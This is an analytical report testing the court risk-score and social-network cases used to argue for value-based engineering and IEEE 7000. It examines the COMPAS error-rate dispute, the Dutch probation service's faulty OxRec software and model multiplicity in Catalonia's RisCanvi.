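# Biased Court Risk Scores and Manipulable Social Networks as Arguments for Value-Based Engineering

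## The cases and the claim built on them

Value-based engineering (VBE) is a method for designing information systems. A team asks the people a planned system will affect which of their values are at stake, such as privacy or safety, and turns the answers into requirements that engineers can build and check. Sarah Spiekermann, who chairs the Institute for Information Systems and Society at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna), developed the method. Much of it went into IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021. Advocates of VBE cite a string of technological failures to explain why the industry needs it. Two kinds of failure involve ordinary, widely used software: programs that give courts biased predictions of who will reoffend, and social networks that can be used to manipulate their members.

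The most compact version of the argument is a single sentence in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. After recalling the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and the Volkswagen scandal, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) write that "several studies" had revealed the "potential bias and manipulability of software systems", and they give judicial systems and social networks as examples. They do not name the studies, and none of the article's 23 references is about courts or social networks. The sentence also does not specify which fault belongs to which system, though most readers will presumably associate the bias with the courts and the manipulability with the networks.

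Spiekermann had told the story at more length a year earlier, in English and German versions of much the same article. The English version, *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021), starts with the 2016 votes for Brexit in Britain and Donald Trump in the United States. It says investigative journalists later showed that both decisions "were manipulated via social networks". Spiekermann adds that this was possible only because the platforms' technical architecture allowed it, and names three parts of that architecture: the application programming interfaces, or APIs (which let outside programs fetch a platform's data), the way platforms authenticated users, and the systematic profiling of those users. The next sentence is about AI systems that mislead judges into false prejudices or credit university applicants with qualifications they do not have. The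 article gives no reference for any of these claims.

In the German version, *Value-based Engineering*, Spiekermann (2021) words the claims more strongly and documents them better. It calls the manipulation of the two votes "massive" and focuses mainly on Facebook. For the judges, mostly American ones, Spiekermann now cites *Machine Bias*, a 2016 report by the investigative newsroom ProPublica on a risk tool, which uses a questionnaire and a formula to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. For the university applicants, Spiekermann cites a magazine article about the algorithm Britain used to award exam grades in 2020. The German version still cites no source for the manipulation of the votes, the gravest of the charges.

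Spiekermann's German text also includes a short diagnosis that the English one lacks. It suggests that AI systems go wrong in these ways because they are not transparent enough, because they were trained for a different purpose, or because their data are unsuitable or poor. It concludes that the industry needs more foresight and more systematic ethical planning so that problems do not arise on such a scale.

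### The inference

The argument in these passages is that designers' choices about data, interfaces and purposes harmed courts and electorates. On this account, designers could have foreseen the harm and chosen differently if they had asked about values before they built anything. Companies should therefore address ethics while designing a system, because afterwards is too late.

Spiekermann writes that technical departments tend to leave ethics alone until they can no longer ignore a problem, such as when an audit finds a security hole, a new law demands more privacy, or penalties and bad press are on the way, and argues against this habit. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) reports that most scholars in the field agree that attending to stakeholders' values early can reduce harm. It adds that these harms vary with the technology and its setting,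 and that the law often does not cover them, so they surprise anyone who has made no such effort.

When the standard came out, Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of IEEE's standards association, said in the launch statement (IEEE, 2021) that "only" by putting ethical concerns first "at the outset of design" could manufacturers responsibly align their products with the values of customers and society. He was calling early attention to ethics necessary, a stronger claim than Spiekermann and Winkler's remark about scholarly agreement, which presents it as helpful. The standard's introduction, reproduced in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), has a nearly identical sentence without the words about the outset, although the sentence before it recommends considering ethical issues early in a system's life. The introduction does not mention courts or social networks.

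The steps can fail independently, so it helps to consider them separately. A risk tool might produce skewed scores that judges mostly ignore, in which case the bias is real but harms defendants less than it appears to. A platform might leak data to a political campaign that then fails to change anyone's vote. Some harms come from design, but no reasonable person could have foreseen them at the time. Even when designers could have foreseen a harm, the company may be able to repair it after release, which would undercut the conclusion even if every factual premise were true.

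ProPublica's report has also been used to argue for a method other than VBE. In *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) start from the same report and conclude that people should design algorithms with care and engage with problems in advance, but they recommend value sensitive design (VSD), the older approach from which VBE descends. So even if the court case makes a good argument for ethics at the design stage, choosing VBE in particular requires a further reason.

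### What counts as bias

In this report, "algorithmic bias" follows the definition that most of this literature goes back to, which Batya Friedman, the founder of VSD, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 1996. As Simon and colleagues quote it, a computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. A system does this by denying people something good, or assigning them something bad, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a biased program is one that somebody finds unfair.

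The definition needs both adverbs. A program that makes random mistakes, affecting everyone alike, is unreliable but not biased. A program that refuses large loans to everybody without an income systematically treats one group worse, but on grounds that most people would accept. The definition does not settle what makes a ground unreasonable, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Simon and colleagues mention a count of more than twenty notions of fairness in AI research within a few years.

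Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by where it comes from:

- **Pre-existing bias** is in society, or in the heads of influential individuals, before the system exists. It usually gets in without anyone intending it. If a bank's staff turned down applicants from one part of town for decades, a program that learns from their decisions will turn them down too.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the tools, from borrowing an algorithm made for another setting, or from forcing something qualitative into numbers. A questionnaire that scores "stable family life" from 0 to 3 might give a low mark to a child whom grandparents are raising perfectly well, and households of that kind may be commoner in one group than in another.
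- **Emergent bias** appears once people use the system, typically some time after the designers have finished. Social values may have changed, or the users may not be the ones the designers had in mind. A ticket machine with written instructions works well enough until the operator installs it where many passengers cannot read the language.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst later drew finer distinctions in a 2016 paper on programs that learn from data, which Simon and colleagues summarise. They locate bias in the choice of what to predict, the training data, the selection of inputs, and proxy variables. A proxy variable is an input, such as neighbourhood, that carries information about a trait the system does not record, such as ethnicity. A program's predictions can therefore still depend on ethnicity after it has been removed from the inputs.

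The older classification is more useful for testing the claim about design because its three types of bias relate differently to designers' work. Designers introduce technical bias themselves. Pre-existing bias comes from outside, and they can at most notice it and decide how to respond, which may include not building the system. Emergent bias appears only after the design work is finished. Friedman and Nissenbaum thought designers could anticipate much of it by considering the contexts in which people would use a system. But they intended their classification both for avoiding bias during design and for correcting it in systems already running, and they did not present correction as a poor substitute for avoidance. Simon and colleagues report the criticism that research on fair machine learning has concentrated on pre-existing bias and neglected the other types.

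### Two senses of manipulability

Spiekermann and Winkler don't define "manipulability", which can mean two different things. The first is how far a system lets its operator steer users covertly. A company that runs a social network decides what each member sees, and it can choose content to keep people online or sell them something, without their knowing how it chooses. The second is how far a system lets outsiders steer its outputs. Outsiders can use fake accounts or targeted advertisements to get material in front of members, and the operator may be a victim or merely careless.

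Spiekermann's account of the 2016 votes combines two kinds of manipulation, covert steering by a network's operator and abuse by outsiders. The operator gains power over members by profiling them for its own commercial purposes, while open interfaces and lax authentication give outsiders access. The Cambridge Analytica affair fits this description best, although Spiekermann does not name it. In that case, a political consultancy obtained Facebook profiles that an outside developer had harvested through an app. The two kinds of manipulation are connected, since the profiles that help an operator target its members are also useful to outsiders, but they require different things from a design method. Abuse by outsiders is close to a security problem, and a team can list the likely attacks and guard against them. Covert steering by the operator may be the purpose of the business, in which case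 the designers don't need a method to discover it, but they do need managers who are willing to give it up.

Either fault can occur in either system, though court risk scores are usually the example of bias and social networks the example of manipulability. A risk tool can be manipulated if the official who fills in the questionnaire, or a defendant who knows the formula, can shade the answers to get the score he wants. The agency that runs the tool could also influence judges without their noticing by changing the cutoff for the label "high risk". A social network would be biased if it showed advertisements for well-paid jobs mainly to men, or if its filters removed harmless posts in one dialect more often than in another.

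### Where the method comes from

VSD is the oldest of the three subjects discussed below. Friedman, later at the University of Washington, set it out in the mid-1990s, and the Value Sensitive Design Lab's *Publications* page lists a 1996 article of hers named after the approach. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, describe it as a way of designing technology that attends to human values systematically and at every stage. It combines conceptual work on what the relevant values are, empirical work on how people rank them, and technical work on how a system's features help or hinder those values. VSD also insists on considering "indirect stakeholders", people who never use a system but feel its effects, such as defendants when a court uses a risk tool.

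VBE followed about twenty years later. Spiekermann (2020), in *Value-based Engineering*, traces it to her 2016 textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*, and says the name is deliberately stronger, because to "base" a system on values is a much stronger claim than to be "sensitive" to them. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge VSD as the main predecessor and say they have added both ethical theories to guide the search for values and a precise route from values to technical requirements. Two years later, they wrote more bluntly that VSD had more than 200 case studies but still no strict process that a company could follow.

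IEEE 7000 developed alongside VBE. Spiekermann proposed much of the standard's content, wrote the first draft in 2017 and served as vice-chair of the working group under Ali Hessami. She writes in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022) that 154 experts took part at some point and that 93 per cent of the 77 who voted approved the result. ISO and IEC adopted the standard in November 2022. At the launch Spiekermann placed VBE "at the heart of" it, but the two are not identical, and her articles carry a note that they do not necessarily represent IEEE's position. The charges about judges and elections are therefore hers and Winkler's, and IEEE has not endorsed them by publishing the standard.

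According to Technology and Society's article, the working group decided early on that the standard should not be mainly about "better AI", algorithmic accountability or ethical algorithms, because that would have narrowed its mission too much. The court case is largely a dispute about an algorithm, yet it is used to argue for a method whose makers chose not to specialise in algorithms. The official record (IEEE, 2021) dates the project's approval to 30 June 2016, one week after the Brexit referendum and more than four months before Trump's election, so the project cannot have begun as a response to later revelations about how campaigns had used Facebook. When Spiekermann and Winkler introduced the method in 2020, they opened with other troubles, including hate speech, online addiction and Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance. The judges and the two votes became the opening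 examples only in the articles of 2021.

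## How a reoffending score is made

The ProPublica report that Spiekermann cites examines COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). An American company, Northpointe (now Equivant), sells the tool to courts, prisons and probation services. Developers of such a tool make four decisions, any of which can introduce bias: which outcome to predict, which facts about a person to use, how much weight to give each fact, and how to present the result to the official who reads it.

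### What the score predicts

No one has a complete record of the crimes people commit after a court or prison releases them, because the records cover only people the police caught. COMPAS uses rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, object that an arrest is not a conviction, since no court has yet examined the case, and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups.

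The second objection matters more for bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people return to each of two districts, and 400 in each commit another offence. Police patrol the first district heavily and catch half of the offenders there, but they catch only a quarter in the second. The records show 200 rearrests in the first district and 100 in the second, so a formula fitted to these records will rate people from the first district as twice the risk. Testing won't expose the mistake, because the tester compares the predictions with later arrests, which have the same skew. If high scores lead to closer supervision, officers will catch still more people in the first district, and those arrests will go into the data for the next version.

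A stricter definition of reoffending helps to some extent. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, counts people as recidivists only if they commit a new crime, are sentenced to prison for it and actually enter prison, all under a five-year rule. Applying this definition requires care, because trials are slow and some people return to prison for something they did before their first sentence. Staff have to check each case against a complicated set of legal rules, and they do this too irregularly to keep the tool's data up to date. The stricter definition also doesn't fully remove the effect of policing, because most prison sentences begin with an arrest.

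### Inputs and proxies

According to ProPublica, COMPAS draws on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in others from criminal records. The questions cover past arrests, whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and how often the defendant got into fights at school. None is about race. The company has since said that only a small part of the questionnaire is used for the recidivism scores, and the rest is used for separate scales about a person's needs.

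Even so, the question about a parent's imprisonment is a proxy variable for race wherever earlier generations of one racial group went to prison more often than those of others. It may also help predict crime in its own right, so removing it may make the tool less accurate, but keeping it gives some people a higher score because of who their parents are.

Using past arrests as an input raises a further difficulty, because uneven policing then affects both the input and the outcome. The severity of this problem seems to depend on the kind of record. The developers of OxRec, a European risk tool, cite research that found problems with using past arrests as an input, but not with using more serious items such as convictions for violent crime.

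### Weights and bands

The developers next take old cases with known outcomes and use a statistical procedure to find the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. Northpointe has published only an outline of the result for COMPAS. Its guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five items but doesn't give the weights. The score falls with age and with age at first arrest, and rises with a history of violence, a history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education. In 2020 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues tried to reconstruct the formula from the scores of defendants in Florida, and concluded that age affects the score in a more complicated way than the guide suggests. Company employees disputed their analysis, and outsiders can't settle the matter while the weights are secret.

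OxRec's weights are public, so anyone can follow the arithmetic. Two of them appear in the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's critical report on how the probation service uses such tools. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to a person's total and being a woman takes away 1.364. OxRec is a Cox regression, a standard model for the time until an event, and in such a model the total *s* becomes a probability through the formula

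$$P(t) = 1 - S_0(t)^{e^{s}}$$

where $S_0(t)$ is the share of people with a total of zero who have not reoffended by time *t*. If that share were 80 per cent after two years (an invented figure), a person with a total of zero would have a predicted risk of 20 per cent. Drug misuse would multiply the exponent by $e^{0.4117}$, or about 1.5, and bring the risk to 29 per cent. The weights come entirely from the old cases. If those cases come from a country with other courts or another welfare system, the weights will reflect conditions there.

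Most officials want something simpler than a percentage, so the developers divide the scale into bands. OxRec's cutoffs are in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*. For any reoffending within two years, a probability below 30 per cent is "low" and one of 50 per cent or more is "high". For violent reoffending, "high" starts at 30 per cent. In Static-99R, which the Dutch probation service also uses, for male sex offenders, "high" starts at 19.6 per cent. Officers see the word and the points but not the percentage, and the Inspectorate warns that they may misread the word.

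A COMPAS score from 1 to 10 shows how a defendant ranks against a comparison group, which Northpointe calls a norm group. Northpointe divides the norm group into ten equal parts by raw score, and a defendant gets a 7 if their raw score would fall in the seventh part from the bottom. Scores of 8 to 10 count as high risk, so three in ten members of the norm group are rated high risk however few of them go on to commit a crime. The same answers can produce a different score if the agency uses another norm group.

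### OxRec in the Netherlands

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018. Their officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. They used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Inspectorate examined it between January and October 2025, and the government sent its report to parliament on 12 February 2026.

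Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked the tool's developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The predictions were much too high. The developers scaled everyone's result down by the same factor, without changing the Swedish weights. This corrected the average prediction but did not improve the ranking of individuals, which was also less accurate than in Sweden. Ranking is commonly measured by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with 0.5 being no better than a coin toss. This chance was 0.75 in the original Swedish study and 0.68 in the Dutch one.

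The Swedish data covered only prisoners, but Dutch probation officers applied the formula to people who had never been to prison and to suspects who had not been convicted. The Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs also differed from the originals. In Sweden, having a job meant doing at least four hours of paid work a month, while in the Netherlands voluntary work and looking after one's children also counted. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, any resulting unfairness is emergent bias, because the probation service was using a finished formula on people its designers had not had in mind.

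The Inspectorate then compared the probation service's program code with the published formula and found three mistakes, all of which had been there since 2018.

- The programmers had swapped the formula for detained people with the one for people not in detention. The swap made risk look too high for the second group and too low for the first.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. Because of the swap, this happened to give them the right formula.
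- The weight for drug misuse in the prediction of general reoffending was 0.512 when it should have been 0.571. By the Cox formula, this made the predicted rate of reoffending for people who misuse drugs about 6 per cent too low.

Two further errors came from inputs that the Dutch version leaves out. The original included severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which raises the score. The Dutch test data had no information on it, so the software scored every client as having no such illness, and officers had no way to enter one. The original also included migration background, which the probation service removed to avoid discrimination. But the software still gave every client 30.75 per cent of the weight for migration background, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. Filling a gap with an average is normal when researchers study a whole population, but in individual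 scores it produces an error for nearly everyone. The clean way to drop an input is to fit all the weights again, which the probation service never did.

The Inspectorate ran every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, through both the intended formula and the actual software to see how much the results differed.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with risk understated | 75% | 58% |
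| Average understatement | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overstatement | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Risk category as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

So the category for general reoffending differed from what the formula should have given in just over 21 per cent of combinations, and about two-thirds of those errors understated the risk. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported this as the system being wrong 20 per cent of the time, which is easy to misunderstand because the simulation did not measure whether the people concerned reoffended.

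The 21 per cent is a share of possible combinations of characteristics, not of real clients. Each combination counts once, so a rare one, such as a married pensioner with a high income and a psychosis, weighs as much as a common one, such as a young single man. Severe mental illness is presumably far more common among the combinations than in the caseload, which probably makes understatement look more frequent than it was. The intended formula also seems to have included migration background. If so, some of the measured error comes from the decision not to score people by their origin, which few would call a mistake. I would therefore not multiply 21 per cent by 43,500 to estimate how many people are misjudged each year.

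The software faults are beyond dispute, but their effect on anyone's sentence is unknown. OxRec was the last thing officers had to complete before giving their own verdict, and they were told in a training podcast that their unaided judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. Their verdict matched the tool's in 78 per cent of cases. The Inspectorate could not establish how often they would have reached the same verdict without the tool, and it did not examine how prosecutors and judges used the advice.

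### The warning about ethnic profiling

Long before anybody looked at OxRec's code, people had raised the separate question of whether it discriminated. OxRec uses a neighbourhood score, and people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued in a Dutch law journal that the score could therefore indirectly stand for ethnicity and lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that the Dutch version did not include a question about ethnicity.

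An opposition member of parliament raised the matter with Sander Dekker, then minister for legal protection. In his written answers, part of Van Nispen and Dekker (2020), *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, Dekker said the probation service had required from the start of development in 2017 that the tool record nothing about ethnicity. He also said that the neighbourhood score, which the software derived from a client's postcode and official statistics, measured socio-economic status, which research showed affected the risk of reoffending. That is true, but an input can measure socio-economic status and still be a proxy for ethnicity, and Dekker gave no evidence that this one was not.

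OxRec's developers defended the tool more fully in 2022. They wrote that the neighbourhood score has little influence, since each step up a ten-step scale of deprivation multiplies the predicted rate of reoffending by only 1.03. Adjusting for immigrant status in the Swedish data did not change that figure. They found no sign in the Dutch test that the tool systematically overestimated risk, and thought an error affecting a group as large as ethnic minorities would have been visible. They also argued that the alternative, human judgement, may be less accurate, more biased and harder to inspect.

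The last point is serious and applies to every risk tool, but the others are weaker. Nine steps of 1.03 compound to a difference of about 30 per cent between the least and most deprived neighbourhoods. A test on the whole population can miss an overestimate for one group if an underestimate for another cancels it out, and the developers conceded that certainty would require testing ethnic groups separately. Their test also used the published formula, whereas the probation service was using a version with two parts swapped.

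The probation service had said that the neighbourhood score moved predictions by 0 to 2 per cent on average, but this claim of little influence also weakened its case for using the score. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income level, both OxRec inputs, as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its standards, an agency may use them only if it meets strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the tool. The Inspectorate reasoned that an input with minimal impact probably does not. It found that the probation service had not met the conditions for either input and concluded that using them was prohibited.

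The finding is that a justification was missing. It does not establish that people with a migration background received higher scores than their later conduct warranted, because neither the probation service nor the Inspectorate had measured that. After five years, the warning had not led to a study of the question. Jessica Westerik, the probation service's director, told Dutch television that the service had taken the warning "very seriously" but had thought the scientific evidence for the two inputs was sufficient, DutchNews.nl reported.

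### Suspension and repair

The Inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025, and they corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. They stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The state secretary for justice called this a pause in the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). Officers would go on assessing risk with their structured questionnaire and have a colleague check the result. OxRec would return once the probation service had verified the software and made the other improvements. The state secretary also wrote that nobody could establish whether the errors had changed any advice or sentence, because the officers' judgements could not be reconstructed.

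A few weeks later Van Bruggen, a successor in the post, answered questions from Coenradie, a member of parliament who was more worried about lenient scores than about discrimination (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*). Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring inputs such as income could make estimates less realistic, and said the probation service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions, which it was still investigating. Van Bruggen knew of no case in which a score had demonstrably led to an undeserved heavier punishment. Westerik had been a little less definite. She could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely. Parliament was to get an update in the autumn of 2026. The tool's entry in the Algorithm Register was changed on 16 February to "in development", with a note that the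 Dutch validation was being repeated.

OxRec is an awkward case for the argument about design because its adopters did so much early. They set a condition about ethnicity, commissioned a validation before use, and chose a tool with a published formula. Spiekermann's diagnosis fits in part, since the data were unsuitable and the purpose had changed, but a lack of transparency was not the problem. The swapped formulas went unnoticed for seven years because nobody properly checked the software against a formula that anyone could download. The decision not to record ethnicity also left open what to do about postcodes. A more thorough inquiry into values at the start might have caught the postcode problem, but it would probably not have caught the swapped formulas, which needed ordinary software testing.

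### Equally accurate models, different scores

Even when an agency has suitable data and correct code, several formulas may predict reoffending about equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. When it occurs, a prisoner's label depends on which formula the agency happened to adopt.

Singh and Castillo, of TU Wien and Barcelona's Universitat Pompeu Fabra, measured how often this happens with the inputs of RisCanvi, the Catalan tool. With help from researchers at Catalonia's justice department, they turned the legal definition of recidivism into a program and applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They fitted simple formulas with whole-number weights to the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score, which RisCanvi does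 not guarantee. They ran a computer search from ten starting points and kept formulas whose error on the earlier releases was within one percentage point of that of the best formula found from the same starting point. The formulas' error rates also had to differ little between groups by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 formulas.

Two of the 78 formulas, picked at random, gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91 per cent of the time. If *r* of *K* formulas predict that somebody will return to prison, then *r*(*K* − *r*) of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs disagree about that person. With 78 formulas there are 3,003 pairs, and an even split would leave 1,521 of them in disagreement. Singh and Castillo also proved how low the average agreement can fall for a given error rate. Agreement is lowest when the formulas' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the population.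 For formulas that are each wrong about 35 per cent of people, which is roughly how the study's basic formulas did in the 2019 test, the minimum is about 54 per cent. The actual figure was far higher because the formulas were mostly wrong about the same people.

Singh and Castillo conclude that multiplicity need not be severe. That seems right on average, but all 78 formulas gave the same prediction for only about 70 per cent of people. The rest numbered more than 500 in a single year's releases, and most of them were close to the cutoff. The weights also varied considerably between formulas, even where the predictions agreed. Earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, had found substantial disagreement, and Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional conditions may have narrowed the range of formulas. Their results come from one prison system and one simple type of formula.

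Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces. Castillo (2026) shared TU Wien's summary of the work in November under the motto "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". In the 2019 test, this rule wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43 per cent for the basic formulas. But it missed 31 per cent of those who returned, compared with 17 per cent for the basic formulas and 84 per cent for RisCanvi in its present form. Singh and Castillo justify this trade-off by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and accept that it leaves the public with more of the risk.

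## The dispute over COMPAS error rates

Under the rule Singh and Castillo propose, a tool would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more who go on to reoffend. ProPublica measured both kinds of error in its 2016 audit of COMPAS. It found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and more often missed white defendants who went on to reoffend.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, and dropped them when a woman ran after the pair saying the things belonged to her child. The 18-year-old had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed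 robbery, and he got a 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. Any tool that estimates probabilities will produce some pairs like this, so the charge of bias depends on how common they are.

### ProPublica's audit

The figures are in a companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people through a public records request. Broward mainly uses COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They then searched county court records up to 1 April 2016 for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong.

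The reporters counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them within two years for a new offence that led to a jail booking. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. Northpointe's own guide gives the same two-year period for the score. After removing people they could not follow for long enough, the reporters had 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

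Counting errors requires a yes-or-no prediction, but COMPAS sorts scores into three bands. ProPublica merged the medium band (5 to 7) with the high band (8 to 10) because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Below, a "high" score means 5 or more unless stated otherwise.

The published counts are enough to calculate every measure in the dispute. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffended. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had a high score, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low score.

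| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| High scores that proved correct | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |
| Low scores that proved correct | 990 of 1,522 = 65.0% | 1,139 of 1,600 = 71.2% |

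The second and third rows support ProPublica's charge. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high score, while white reoffenders were far more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low score. The score for violent crime showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants. That score was also much less reliable, since only about one in five people with a high score was later arrested for a violent offence.

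ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a high score, in a statistical model that held age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending constant. Readers often confuse this claim, which is about what produces the scores, with the one about error rates, which only describe how the scores turned out. The later criticism has damaged the claim from the statistical model much more than the one about error rates.

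### Northpointe's reply and the rejoinder

Northpointe replied in a 2016 report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that they tested for predictive parity, which holds when a high-risk label is correct equally often in every group. ProPublica had instead grouped people by whether they later reoffended and compared their scores. Predictive parity is closer to a judge's position, because a judge knows the score but not what the defendant will do. On this test the two groups look much alike, with 63 per cent of high scores correct for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. The small difference is in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica reported, since high scores were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

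A second rejoinder came from two criminologists and an official of the federal courts' administrative office, in the September 2016 issue of the journal *Federal Probation*. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, wrote that they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk tools at sentencing. They applied the usual standard for bias in educational and psychological tests, which is that a given score should predict the same outcome whoever gets it. This property is called calibration. In symbols, if *S* is the score, *Y* = 1 means that a person reoffends, and *b* and *w* are the two groups, then for every value *s*

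$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ b) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ w)$$

Predictive parity requires that, among everyone who scores above a cutoff, the same share of each group reoffends. A calibrated score can fail this test because, above the cutoff, one group may have more 9s and the other more 5s.

COMPAS came close to meeting this standard. In the low band, 29 per cent of white and 35 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 53 and 56 per cent in the medium band and 73 and 75 per cent in the high band. Flores and colleagues found that adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups, at 0.69 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

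They also objected that COMPAS's recidivism scales were developed for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. If so, that is a criticism of Broward County, which was using the scales on such defendants, and it gives more reason to check the results there. Their other objection was that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands, which forced a yes-or-no answer on a tool that gives probabilities. They wrote that this error discredited ProPublica's main finding.

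Their own recalculation doesn't support that conclusion. When they merged the bands as ProPublica had, they got false positive rates of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants. When they counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high, the rates fell to 14 and 5 per cent, so the gap narrowed in percentage points but grew as a ratio. ProPublica had also tried the stricter cutoff and got a similar result. Chouldechova found the imbalance across the whole range of cutoffs.

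### Why the measures conflict

On the same data, the tool was roughly fair by one measure and plainly unfair by another. Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, proved from the definitions alone that this was not a coincidence.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. The group has *pN* reoffenders, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

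$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

ProPublica's counts can be used to check the formula. For Black defendants, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 44.8 per cent. For white defendants, they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, and their product is 23.5 per cent.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do. The exceptions are tools whose high-risk labels are always right or always wrong, and no risk tool in use is close to either extreme.

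The formula can also be used to estimate the size of the effect. If COMPAS had had the same rates for Black defendants as for white ones on the other two measures, with 59.1 per cent of high scores correct and 47.7 per cent of reoffenders missed, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 38 per cent, against 23.5 per cent for white defendants. The real gap was wider because the tool also identified a larger share of Black reoffenders, and an imperfect tool that identifies more reoffenders also flags more people wrongly. Unequal base rates therefore guarantee a disparity on at least one measure, but they don't determine the particular disparity found in Broward.

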